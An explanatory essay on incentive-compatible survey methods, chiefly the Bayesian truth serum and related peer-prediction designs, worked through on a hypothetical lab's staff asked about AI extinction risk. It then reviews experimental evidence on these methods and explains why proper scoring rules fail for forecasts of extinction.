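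In Kuran's model, the reward for taking a side depends on how much public support it has, so learning that others privately agree encourages a researcher to speak up only if the researcher expects some of them to do so too. This could also help sceptics, since alignment researchers with longer timelines might find it easier to say so if they learned that most of their peers did not expect AGI within five years.

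Telling researchers what their peers think may not change their behaviour if it has other causes. Michael and colleagues wondered why NLP researchers did not do more interdisciplinary work if 82% of them wanted it. They suggested that few people knew how to get useful results from it, in which case learning that the idea was popular would not help much.

A survey team could repeat the Saudi experiment at a lab by telling a random half of the staff how many colleagues shared their view, then asking everyone for permission to publish their estimate under their name. The team would first need to be confident in the figure. If worried staff had been four times as likely as others to reply, the figure would overstate how many colleagues agreed with them, and the team would be using it to encourage them to take a career risk.

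## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward honest answers?

A survey team can also use people's guesses about their colleagues' answers to pay them for honesty. If the question were whether it will rain tomorrow, the team could wait a day and pay whoever was right. Nobody can check what a researcher believes about AI, so the team has to compare her answer with other people's. Economists call such methods *peer prediction*.

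An invented example will show how these methods differ. The staff of a large lab must answer yes or no when asked whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Those who sincerely believe it does are "yes-believers", whatever they answer, and the rest are "no-believers". Everyone knows that yes-believers make up either 30% or 60% of the staff. Before considering their own opinions, they all think the two percentages are equally likely.

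Each person's own opinion is evidence about which share is right. A random employee is twice as likely to be a yes-believer if the share is 60%, so a yes-believer puts the chance of 60% at 2/3. A no-believer puts it at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 4/11. They therefore expect different shares of yes-believers:

- yes-believer: 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%
- no-believer: 4/11 × 60% + 7/11 × 30% = 41%

This is the rational version of the false consensus effect, and every method below depends on it.

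### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose the team pays $10 to anyone whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. A no-believer expects 59% of the others to say no, so he says no. A yes-believer expects an even split, so the money gives her no reason to be honest. If she suspects that even a few other yes-believers will hide their view, she expects to earn more by saying no. If the possible shares of yes-believers had been 10% and 40%, she would have expected only 34% of the others to say yes, and lying would have earned her more on average even if everyone else were honest.

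Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to remove this bias towards the popular answer. The team works out what each answer implies about a colleague's answer, and pays for the quality of that implied prediction. In the example, it treats "yes" as a prediction that a colleague has a 50% chance of saying yes, and "no" as a prediction of 41%. It scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting their true probability. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to whatever the colleague actually says. The yes-believer thinks a yes and a no equally likely, so she expects:

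- if she says yes: 0.5 ln 0.50 + 0.5 ln 0.50 = −0.693
- if she says no: 0.5 ln 0.41 + 0.5 ln 0.59 = −0.710

A researcher who believes the answer is "no" expects −0.677 for answering "no" and −0.693 for answering "yes". Researchers who believe "yes" and those who believe "no" both expect slightly more from answering honestly, and the team can add a fixed sum to keep the payments positive.

Respondents don't have to calculate anything, but the team does, and it needs to know the 30%, the 60% and how likely people think each one is. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings, which is reasonable for restaurants. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, point out that a new question has no such history. A question about extinction that people may never have answered candidly has none either.

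Private knowledge about the colleague is also a problem. An employee who has heard her manager's opinion and thinks the team may score her against the manager can earn more by answering as the manager would.

Simply paying people for matching others' answers can still work when they have no idea beforehand which answer is common. In Dawes's simplest case, people on both sides expect most others to agree with them, so both do best by answering honestly. AI researchers have probably heard too much about each other's opinions for such payments to work.

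### Prelec's formula

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the *Bayesian truth serum* (BTS) in 2004. It spares the team from having to know what respondents expect, because it asks them. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* receives the sum of two scores:

information score = ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ)

prediction score = Σ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ), added up over all the possible answers *j*

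*x̄* is the share of the group that gave an answer, *y* is this person's prediction of that share, and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, which comes from averaging their logarithms. The information score is positive if the person's answer is more common than the group predicted.

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A yes-believer does best by predicting 50%, which is what she really expects, for an expected score of −0.041. Her expected score falls to −0.061 if she predicts the likelier share, 60%, and to −0.058 if she copies the no-believers' 41%.

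The information scores assume that everyone else is honest. If the true share of "yes" is 60%, the 60% of staff who answer "yes" predict a share of 50%, and the other 40% predict 40.9%. The geometric mean of their predictions is 0.50^0.6 × 0.409^0.4 = 46.1%, so "yes" earns ln(0.600 / 0.461) = +0.26. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| | True share 30% | True share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who say yes | 30% | 60% |
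| Predicted share for "yes" (geometric mean) | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Information score for "yes" | −0.37 | +0.26 |
| Staff who say no | 70% | 40% |
| Predicted share for "no" (geometric mean) | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| Information score for "no" | +0.22 | −0.29 |

Nobody knows in advance which column applies, so each person weighs the two by how likely they think each share is:

- yes-believer who says yes: 2/3 × 0.26 − 1/3 × 0.37 = +0.05
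- yes-believer who says no: −2/3 × 0.29 + 1/3 × 0.22 = −0.12
- no-believer who says yes: 4/11 × 0.26 − 7/11 × 0.37 = −0.14
- no-believer who says no: −4/11 × 0.29 + 7/11 × 0.22 = +0.03

Both do better by telling the truth, because each thinks that the people who disagree underestimate how common her view is. The yes-believer expects 50% of the staff to say yes and knows that the no-believers predict only 41%, so she thinks the group's average prediction, which must be below 50%, is too low. Similarly, the no-believer expects 59% to say no, while the yes-believers predict only 50%.

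The formula doesn't penalise a minority view, because it compares an answer's share with the share the group predicted for it, not with the other answer's share. An answer earns ln 2 = +0.69 if 10% of people give it when the group predicted 5%, but −0.05 if 90% give it when the group predicted 95%. If everyone at a lab knows that either 5% or 20% of staff believe the answer is yes, and thinks the two equally likely before considering their own view, someone who believes yes is certain to be in the minority. That person still expects to score +0.18 for saying yes and −0.05 for saying no.

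The group's total scores always add up to zero, so some people must end up below zero. In the main example, an honest no-believer expects a total of about −0.01, including his prediction score. A survey team would have to add a fixed fee to persuade him to take part.

### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation assumed that everyone started with the same beliefs about how common the view was, called a *common prior*, and changed them only in response to their own opinion. Because of this assumption, the yes-believer can be sure that no-believers predict 41% and that her own expectation is higher. In this example, "yes" is the better answer for anyone who puts the chance that the share is 60% above about 52%. A yes-believer who works on a team of sceptics might conclude from their conversations that the chance is only 40%. She would then expect to score −0.12 for telling the truth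 and +0.02 for lying.

The argument also fails if everyone already knows the true share. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% of those asked put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If a group of researchers all believed this figure was true of their group, they would all predict 47% whatever their own view, and neither answer could be expected to be surprisingly common. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, suggest combining a trait whose distribution is well known with one whose distribution isn't. In their example, respondents give their gender and favourite drink together and predict how common each combination is.

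A large sample justifies treating the share who say yes as exactly 30% or 60%. With thousands of respondents, one person's answer and chance hardly affect the share. In a small group, both can change it noticeably, and the scoring may no longer reward honesty.

The table also assumes that everyone else answers honestly. Suppose instead that half of the yes-believers say no out of fear, and that their colleagues don't suspect this and still predict 50% or 41%. Then only 15% or 30% will say yes, well below the predictions in both cases. A yes-believer who has noticed the concealment expects a score of −0.64 for "yes" and +0.32 for "no", so BTS would reward her for hiding her view too. If everyone knew about the fear and lowered their predictions to match, honesty would again score higher, but by only half the previous margin. BTS is therefore least reliable where people hide their views and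 their colleagues haven't realised it, which is also where an outsider would most want to use it.

The Bayesian truth serum has stable outcomes other than honesty. If everyone who believed yes answered no, everyone who believed no answered yes, and they all adjusted their predictions of others' answers to match, they would earn the same as if they had all been honest. It is hard to see why staff would coordinate on such a swap, or how they could without talking to each other.

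This shows only that honesty earns the higher expected score. To conclude that people will be honest, one must also assume that they care only about maximising their score, an assumption Prelec (2019) lists in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*. An AI researcher with an employer, a funder or a cause cares about other things too.

In the example, honesty is worth about 0.17 points to a believer of either kind. At $100 a point that is $17, which won't persuade an employee who thinks candour could lose her a promotion. Miller and colleagues note that the designer of a payment scheme can scale up all the payments to outweigh any outside interest up to a chosen size. To outweigh a fear worth $10,000, the team would have to pay about $58,000 a point. An honest yes-believer would then lose about $26,000 if the true share turned out to be 30%, so the team would have to give everyone at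 least that much beforehand, or about $8 million for 300 staff. Even then the team would be guessing, since it can't know how much each person expects to lose by telling the truth.

Large payments also create a new risk of exposure. If 60% of respondents truly believe the answer is yes, those who honestly answer yes score about +0.24 points and those who honestly answer no score −0.36. Anyone who saw an employee's payment and the published results could work out her answer.

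### Designs for small groups and simpler payments

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that BTS can reward lying in a group of three. In their example, a respondent expects −0.45 for the truth and +0.30 for a lie. The same happens if only three people at the AI lab take the survey. The version of BTS for finite groups calculates how common an answer is without counting the person being scored. With three people, it uses one colleague's answer at a time, giving that answer a share of 67% and the opposite answer 33%. A respondent who believes the answer is "no" and says so gains ln(0.67 / 0.59) = +0.12 if the colleague also says "no", but loses ln(0.33 / 0.50) = −0.41 if the colleague says "yes". Summed over both colleagues, his expected information score is −0.19 for "no" and −0.01 for "yes", so he expects to score higher by lying.

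Their alternative, *robust BTS*, collects the same answers and predictions but combines them differently. To score Ann, the team picks two of her colleagues, Ben and Carla. It takes Ben's prediction of the share who will say yes and measures its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. It raises Ben's figure by that distance if Ann said yes and lowers it by the same distance if she said no. If Ben predicted 41%, the adjusted figure is 82% if Ann said yes and 0% if she said no. The team treats the adjusted figure *y* as a forecast of Carla's answer, and pays Ann 2*y* − *y*² if Carla says yes and 1 − *y*² if she says no. It also pays Ann separately for her own prediction, using the same formula.

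Ben's prediction reflects his opinion but not Ann's. Her honest answer moves his prediction in the direction her own evidence supports, and this payment formula pays more for a figure closer to her true expectation. If Ann is a yes-believer, she expects 0.58 for answering "yes" and 0.50 for "no". If she is a no-believer, she expects 0.59 for "no" and 0.52 for "yes".

Robust BTS works for any group of three or more and never pays a negative amount. A respondent under the original formula can receive an infinitely bad score by predicting that nobody will say yes if somebody then does. But robust BTS handles only questions with two possible answers, and it still assumes that respondents share a common prior.

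*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the predictions with a decision to trade. Suppose the organiser creates an asset that will pay $1,000 times the share of staff who say yes. Yes-believers think it is worth $500 and no-believers think it is worth $409. After everyone has answered, the organiser draws a random price between $0 and $1,000. People who said yes may buy the asset from the organiser at that price, and people who said no may sell it to the organiser. A trade goes through only if most people on the other side also want to trade.

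If everyone else is honest, trades happen only at prices between $409 and $500. A yes-believer who said yes can buy for less than she thinks the asset is worth. If she had said no, she could only sell it for less than she thinks it is worth, so she would refuse and earn nothing. The rules are much easier to follow than a sum of logarithms, and nobody has to state a percentage.

The incentive is small, however. The price falls in the useful range only 9% of the time, and the yes-believer's expected profit is $1,000 × (0.50 − 0.409)² / 2, or about $4. Baillon also gives a version for groups as small as four, in which each person trades on the answers of the three others. Like robust BTS, these markets need a yes-or-no question. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) uses Bayesian markets to combine people's information about events whose outcome nobody will ever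 learn.

*Choice-matching*, the method that Cvitanić and colleagues propose, allows more than two answers. It pays each person a weighted average of two prediction scores:

*λS* + (1 − *λ*)*S̄*

*S* is the score for her own prediction of how the group will answer, *S̄* is the average score of the other people who gave the same answer, and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the team chooses. If the others are honest, part of a yes-believer's pay depends on people who predicted 50% if she says yes, and on people who predicted 41% if she says no. She thinks 50% is the better prediction, so she wants to be grouped with the people who made it. Under the BTS prediction score, she expects *S̄* to be −0.041 if she says yes and −0.058 if she says no.

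Respondents receive nothing if their colleagues leave any possible answer unused, so there is no reward for everyone agreeing to give the same answer. The group must have at least two more people than there are possible answers, so six people could choose among four ranges of extinction probability. In a large survey, most respondents could skip predicting how others will answer, and their pay would depend entirely on others who gave the same answer as them. That would suit busy researchers who resent long questionnaires.

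Choice-matching can give people a reason to lie if they think one camp is better at predicting others' answers. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of a survey about occupations, where respondents might pretend to be labour economists because labour economists know how common each job is. Similarly, a sceptic who thought that worried researchers had studied their colleagues' opinions more closely could earn more by claiming to be worried. The team could replace the prediction with another task on which yes-believers and no-believers would make different choices. Bets on AI developments over the next year might work, provided the two camps expect different outcomes.

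These designs reward honesty in smaller groups or under simpler rules, but they all still depend on an assumption about outside incentives. An employee who fears for her job would have the same reason to lie under any of them.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

BTS is meant to get each person to report what they believe, even if they are wrong. It is easy to confuse with a voting rule that uses the same data to try to identify the correct answer to a question. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes this rule, which chooses the answer that is more popular than people predict.

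The voting rule works well when most people make the same mistake. In one survey, 67% of people said that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. People who said yes mostly expected others to agree, while those who said no knew that many others would get it wrong. On average, people predicted that 77% would say yes and 23% would say no. Since 33% said no, that answer was more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly picked it. The rule also agreed with the majority when the majority was right. For example, 64% correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which was more than the average prediction of 59%.

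Applied to the lab, the rule would pick "yes" if the true share were 60%, because the average prediction would be 46%, and "no" if the true share were 30%. The verdict about extinction would be only as good as the evidence behind the staff's opinions. Those who knew about Harrisburg knew a fact that the others didn't, and both sides of the argument over AI risk may feel that they do too. If the whole lab had been persuaded by the same bad argument, comparing votes with predictions wouldn't reveal it.

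BTS scores can also rank respondents by how well they know the group's opinions, though a high scorer could still be completely wrong about extinction. If everyone is honest, a person's total score rises with the probability they gave to the true share. When the true share is 60%, yes-believers outscore no-believers by about 0.6 points because they gave that share a 2/3 chance, while no-believers gave it 4/11.

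The voting rule also depends on honest votes. If the true share were 60% but half of the yes-believers hid their view and their colleagues didn't suspect it, only 30% would say yes. That is below the predicted 46%, so the rule would pick "no".

The 2022 survey of NLP researchers collected the data needed to try the rule on real questions about AI. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, so the rule would have picked "disagree". That answer now looks doubtful because language models have improved so much since then, although new training methods contributed as well as scale. The rule would also pick "disagree" on whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but only by one percentage point, which is too small a gap to be meaningful.

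## Do truth-serum payments make people more honest in practice?

The case for the Bayesian truth serum assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and expect one another to be honest. Real respondents probably don't fully meet either assumption, so only experiments can show whether the payments work. The experimenter must be able to tell when people are lying, which is impossible if the question is what AI researchers believe about extinction. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) made lies detectable by asking people whether they had heard of things that don't exist.

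### Claims to recognise invented names

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses saw a list of 72 historical names, authors, scientific terms and similar items, and said which ones they recognised. Weaver and Prelec had made up 24 of the items. Participants also guessed what share of the other participants would claim to recognise each item, because BTS needs these predictions.

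The experimenters told some participants that a scoring system invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top-scoring third would win $25 each. They asked the rest to be honest and gave $25 to a randomly chosen third of them. In both groups, they offered some people an extra 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

| Payment | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed |
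|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 58% | 20% |
| Random prize, plus 10 cents per claim | 71% | 42% |
| BTS prize | 57% | 14% |
| BTS prize, plus 10 cents per claim | 57% | 14% |

The 10 cents doubled the rate of false claims among people with the random prize but didn't change it among people with the BTS prize. However, Weaver and Prelec deliberately made the prize worth more than people could gain from false claims. Claiming all 72 items would have earned the average BTS participant about $4 extra, while a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33.

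A second experiment, with 117 students, raised the payment for claiming to know an item to 25 cents and showed students their BTS payment after every item. Students who received both payments claimed to know 16% of the invented items, while those who received only the 25 cents claimed to know 55%. Some of the remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. Over half of those who received only BTS payments claimed to know the word "interjunction", which is easy to confuse with "interjection".

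BTS also did better than a solemn oath. In an experiment with 70 people, everyone earned 15 cents per claim. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, while those with BTS payments claimed 21%. The oath seems to have had little effect, though the experiment had no group with neither an oath nor BTS payments. The comparison also favoured BTS, because the people under oath faced no financial penalty for a false claim.

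One result is worrying for a survey of AI researchers. Weaver and Prelec calculated the BTS scores that people in the first experiment would have received if they were in the group offered only the 10 cents per claim. For invented items, a false claim would have earned +0.23 points on average and an honest denial +0.08. Many people in that group exaggerated without expecting others to do the same, so false claims were more common than predicted and BTS would have rewarded them. BTS fails in the same way in the earlier example of a lab where staff hid their views unnoticed.

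Testing with invented names also detects only overclaiming. In the second experiment, BTS lowered claims to recognise Vicente Fox, a real former president of Mexico, by 19 percentage points. Some of that drop may have come from less bluffing, but some may have come from people who half-remembered the name and said no to be safe. An AI researcher who is unsure whether she puts the risk above 10% might also say no to be safe.

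### Psychologists' admissions of misconduct

The closest parallel to AI researchers is academic psychologists, who also had reputations to protect. For a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Of these psychologists, 2,155 (36%) responded, although a third of those who started the survey did not finish it.

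The survey was anonymous, so the team could not pay individuals according to their scores. It gave money to charity instead. It told one group that more truthful answers would bring a larger donation to a charity of their choice, and gave them a link to Prelec's original paper. It told the other group only that it would make a donation for each of them. Seven of the ten practices are shown here:

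| Practice | Admitted, ordinary donation | Admitted, BTS donation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Excluding data after seeing how this changed the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
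| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Excluding falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after the team corrected for making ten comparisons. BTS had a larger proportional effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if it helped people overcome shame. But that pattern was no longer significant without the figures for falsification.

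Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that innocent people would have had to say yes to several of the questions. For example, a careful psychologist who runs dozens of extra checks and leaves the dull ones out of the paper would have to admit to not reporting all of a study's measures. They also objected that John's team had treated the share of researchers who had ever used a practice as its prevalence. If 60% of researchers have left out measures, but do so in only 10% of their studies, the practice affects 6% of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 German psychologists more precisely worded questions, along with how often they used each practice, and got far lower figures.

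Their criticism applies mainly to the estimates of how common misconduct is. Both of John's groups answered the same loose questions, so the wording alone can't explain why the BTS group admitted more. But it may have contributed if reading about a truth-detecting formula made people judge their own borderline cases more strictly. A survey that asked AI researchers whether they had ever toned down their views in public would have the same flaw, because nearly everyone might say yes, including people who had done it in only one interview.

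Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, found another problem, which is that John's team doubted one of the conditions BTS depends on. The team showed this doubt by also asking respondents how many of the psychologists who had done each thing would admit it.

John's team took more admissions as a sign of more honesty, because few people confess to misconduct they haven't committed. That assumption doesn't carry over to AI risk. If BTS raised the share of researchers reporting a high risk, some of the increase could come from people who exaggerate for a cause or who think the organisers want a high number.

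### Independent tests

Prelec, who invented BTS, co-wrote both of these studies. Other teams have found less encouraging results, including in two registered reports, for which a journal approves the hypotheses and planned analysis before the researchers collect data.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated an earlier experiment in which BTS had changed people's answers to four of seven questions about philosophy. They planned for 700 participants in Britain, randomly assigned to four groups. One group received a flat fee and another had BTS. To test the parts of the method separately, a third group had the same chance of a bonus without BTS, and a fourth predicted other people's answers without any bonus. They found no significant difference between BTS and the flat fee, though the study was too small to rule out very slight effects.

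They did find weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes respondents' own. Imagining what others think may lead a respondent to reconsider her own view. Such an effect can't explain the earlier results of Weaver and Prelec or of John's team, because their comparison groups made predictions too. It would matter in a survey of AI researchers that compared BTS with an ordinary questionnaire.

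People have little reason to lie about determinism or the nature of truth, so BTS may have had no dishonesty to remove. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) used sensitive questions instead, asking 877 people how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. Those with BTS agreed less, the opposite of what Neville and Williams had predicted. Suspecting that participants might not trust the promise of a bonus, they also paid one group half of it midway through, but this made no significant difference.

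Either BTS made people less honest, or agreeing with an undesirable statement is a poor measure of honesty. Either would be a problem for using BTS on AI risk, where it is even less clear which answer is embarrassing. The bonuses totaled at most £1, but bonuses were also small in many of the studies that support BTS.

Even very similar experiments have produced different results. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding BTS to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%. Lehmann describes an earlier study of the same kind by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, in which support was 40% in binding votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% in hypothetical ones with BTS. Warning people that others tend to overstate their generosity worked just as well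 as BTS.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Payments that depend on other people's answers can also give a group a reason to stop revealing what they know. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, people's answers don't depend on what they know, and nobody can earn more by changing alone. If a payment scheme rewards agreement and all the staff at a lab say the risk is small, whatever they believe, each of them earns the most by continuing to say so.

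Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people end up in this position. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money. In each round, three players secretly received a virtual sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears, and reported which kind they had. Because all three sweets came from the same house, each player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. The game compared each player's report with that of one other player, chosen at random, and paid according to this table:

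| | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You report M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You report gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here. A player who receives M&M's and expects honesty from the others thinks there is a 59% chance that the other player also has M&M's. She expects to earn 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10 = $0.92 by telling the truth and 0.59 × $0.30 + 0.41 × $1.20 = $0.67 by lying. But if everyone always reports M&M's, each player gets $1.50.

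The players worked this out without being able to talk to each other, though they could see earlier reports. After 20 rounds, about 46% of the groups had settled on always reporting M&M's, and only about 5% had settled on honesty. Gao and colleagues then tried two payment tables that removed the reward for unanimous answers in groups of four, but no group settled on honesty under either. When players received a flat 90 cents a round instead, two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

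The payments therefore made people less honest than no incentive at all. The experiment may exaggerate the danger. Players had many rounds to learn, whereas staff would answer a survey once. The players also had no feelings about their sweets. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) adds that the players saw only the payoffs, whereas a real survey team would tell people that honesty was a good strategy. Kong and colleagues also designed payments for yes-or-no questions under which the honest equilibrium pays more than any other, but a survey team using them would have to know in advance what respondents expect of each other.

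Gao and colleagues tested a simpler payment rule than BTS, but BTS does not remove the problem. Suppose all 300 people in a survey say no, whatever they believe, and predict that 1% will say yes. They would each score almost zero. An honest group's scores also add up to zero, so the group would earn nothing extra by being honest. If one person said yes instead, only 0.33% of the answers would be yes, and that person would score ln(0.33 / 1) = −1.1.

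Staff could reach this outcome without conspiring. If everyone at a lab knows that "the risk is small" is the safe answer and expects colleagues to give it, BTS imposes a financial penalty for candour on top of anything the employer might do.

### The payment or the promise

Most of these experiments changed two things at once by giving participants a chance to win money for honesty and telling them in writing that a scientific formula would reward it. John's team acknowledged that it could not separate the two effects.

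Lehmann uses the term *intimidation method* for telling people that honesty pays without explaining why. He concludes that the method reliably makes answers more accurate, and that most supposed tests of BTS actually test this statement. Neville and Williams' result, which came out shortly after his review, makes "reliably" harder to defend. In one experiment he describes, people reported coin tosses and die rolls and earned more for reporting heads or high numbers. Telling them about BTS reduced cheating, but showing them their scores along the way had little additional effect.

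Some evidence suggests that the payments themselves matter. Weaver and Prelec ran a version of their recognition survey in which 27 people saw what they earned after each item but read nothing about honesty or how the payments worked. They made fewer false claims as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they did at least as well as people who had read the full instructions. But the sample was tiny, and participants had 60 items to learn that claiming to know unfamiliar things lost them money. Their scores were also based on the answers of an earlier group that had mostly been honest. Someone answering a single question about extinction would have no chance to learn and no guarantee that the other respondents were honest.

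Lehmann also describes a test of *peer betting*, a relative of the Bayesian markets in which people trade on how others will answer. The experimenters fully explained the payments and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy. Participants tried harder to find the right answer than people paid a flat fee, and in a second study 10% more of them admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease. They also said they understood the task less well. A separate test of a Bayesian market found no effect on honesty.

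Replacing predictions with a more natural task, as choice-matching allows, can also fail. In a study in Warsaw, researchers asked residents what they would pay for new solar panels and linked their answers to donations for planting trees. The method relied on participants expecting that people who valued one would also value the other. A survey found that only 54% of participants thought so, and 25% thought the opposite.

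The intimidation method could be especially weak with AI researchers. Many of them could easily read Prelec's paper and discover that honesty earns most only if everyone else is honest. They might then distrust the team's other promises, including confidentiality. Lehmann has the same worry about science in general, because survey teams may be saying something false when they tell people that honesty will maximise their earnings. He gives the example of a BTS survey of experts on energy prices. Forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by more than 50%, would have received high scores, while forecasts of 26–50% would have received negative ones, so an expert who sincerely expected a 40% rise would have earned more by lying.

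A survey team could separate the effect of the payment from that of the description, without deceiving anyone, by giving all respondents the same accurate description of BTS and randomly offering some of them $1 a point and others $100. If the two groups answered alike, any benefit of BTS would have to come from the description. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business. He thinks they should have to beat simply asking people, which often works well.

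### Seventeen dollars against a career

Participants in these experiments stood to gain a few dollars by lying, but an AI researcher may be weighing a BTS payment against her career. In the earlier example of a lab, honesty earned about 0.17 points more than lying, or $17 at $100 a point. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an honest answer will reach her employer and cost her $50,000 in pay and shares. Her expected loss from honesty is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50, so lying leaves her $33 better off on average.

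At $100 a point, honesty is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance is below about 1 in 2,900. The same calculation applies to an employee of a safety organisation who privately thinks AI risk is low and fears losing a grant.

This assumes people care only about money, and most don't. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the people most tempted by the 10 cents still passed up an average of $2.89 by not claiming every item. A researcher who dislikes lying may need only a small incentive, and $17 might be enough. But giving up $2.89 to be honest is weak evidence of what people will do with $50,000 at stake.

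Payment can also increase the fear it is meant to overcome. To pay people according to their answers, a survey team has to link each answer to a person, at least until the money arrives, so the survey is confidential at best, not anonymous. If the payment records add a 1-in-2,900 chance of exposure, the extra risk cancels the $17. Weaver and Prelec accept that for stigmatised topics, protecting anonymity may be better than paying for honesty. They cite a study of teenagers in which reports of injecting drugs and some other risky behaviours tripled when a more private computer interview replaced a paper questionnaire.

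Donating to charity, as John's team did, keeps the survey anonymous but gives respondents nothing for themselves. It could still work for people who care about the charity. A team surveying AI researchers would have to choose the list of charities carefully, because a respondent who picks an AI safety group reveals something about her views.

Another option is to pay respondents as soon as they answer. Weaver and Prelec point out that a team can do this by calculating provisional scores from a small first group and using them to reward later respondents. The team could then issue gift-card codes without recording names. The first group would still have to wait for its money, and the value of a gift card could still reveal the respondent's answer.

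### Evidence from AI researchers

The applied studies that Lehmann describes covered research misconduct, crime, energy prices and philosophy, and none asked AI researchers about risk. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers and Caviola and Saad's survey of experts on digital minds both asked people to predict their peers' answers, but neither paid them for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted.

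A test on AI researchers would need a large sample. Suppose BTS had the same average effect as it did on the psychologists, raising the share who give some sensitive answer from 33.0% to 36.6%. By the standard formula, the test would need about 2,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The total is about twice the number of people who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey. An effect as large as the one for unexpected findings, from 27% to 35%, would require about 520 per group. A team could recruit that many from the whole field, but probably not from the staff of a single lab.

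## How can forecasts of AI catastrophe be rewarded if no one could be paid afterwards?

The Bayesian truth serum compares people's answers with one another. Forecasting tournaments usually take the simpler approach of waiting to see who was right. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow can collect a reward the day after, but someone who correctly forecasts that AI will kill everyone won't be alive to collect one. Tournament organisers have tried several ways to get around this problem.

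### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s, both to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters' accuracy, as Witkowski (2021) recounts. The best known is the squared-error rule, also called the Brier score. A forecaster who reports a probability *r* pays a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is *p*, she expects to pay

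*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

Setting the derivative of her expected penalty with respect to *r* to zero gives −2*p*(1 − *r*) + 2(1 − *p*)*r* = 0, so *r* = *p*. Any other report raises her expected penalty by (*r* − *p*)². Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.0900 if she says 10% and 0.0964 if she says 2%. At $10,000 a point, saying 2% costs her an extra $64 on average.

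For very small probabilities, the squared-error rule barely penalizes dishonesty. A forecaster who believes 1% and says 0.1% loses, on average, 81 cents at the same rate. A logarithmic rule, which charges minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, would cost her about $141 on average.

### Why these rules fail for extinction

Suppose the event is human extinction. If it happens, nobody is left to collect the penalty of (1 − *r*)², so the forecaster pays only if humanity survives. She now expects to pay

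(1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest when *r* = 0, whatever she believes. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% should both report zero. The logarithmic rule has the same flaw.

Prediction markets don't help. People in these markets trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. But a contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless even to someone who is sure that everyone will.

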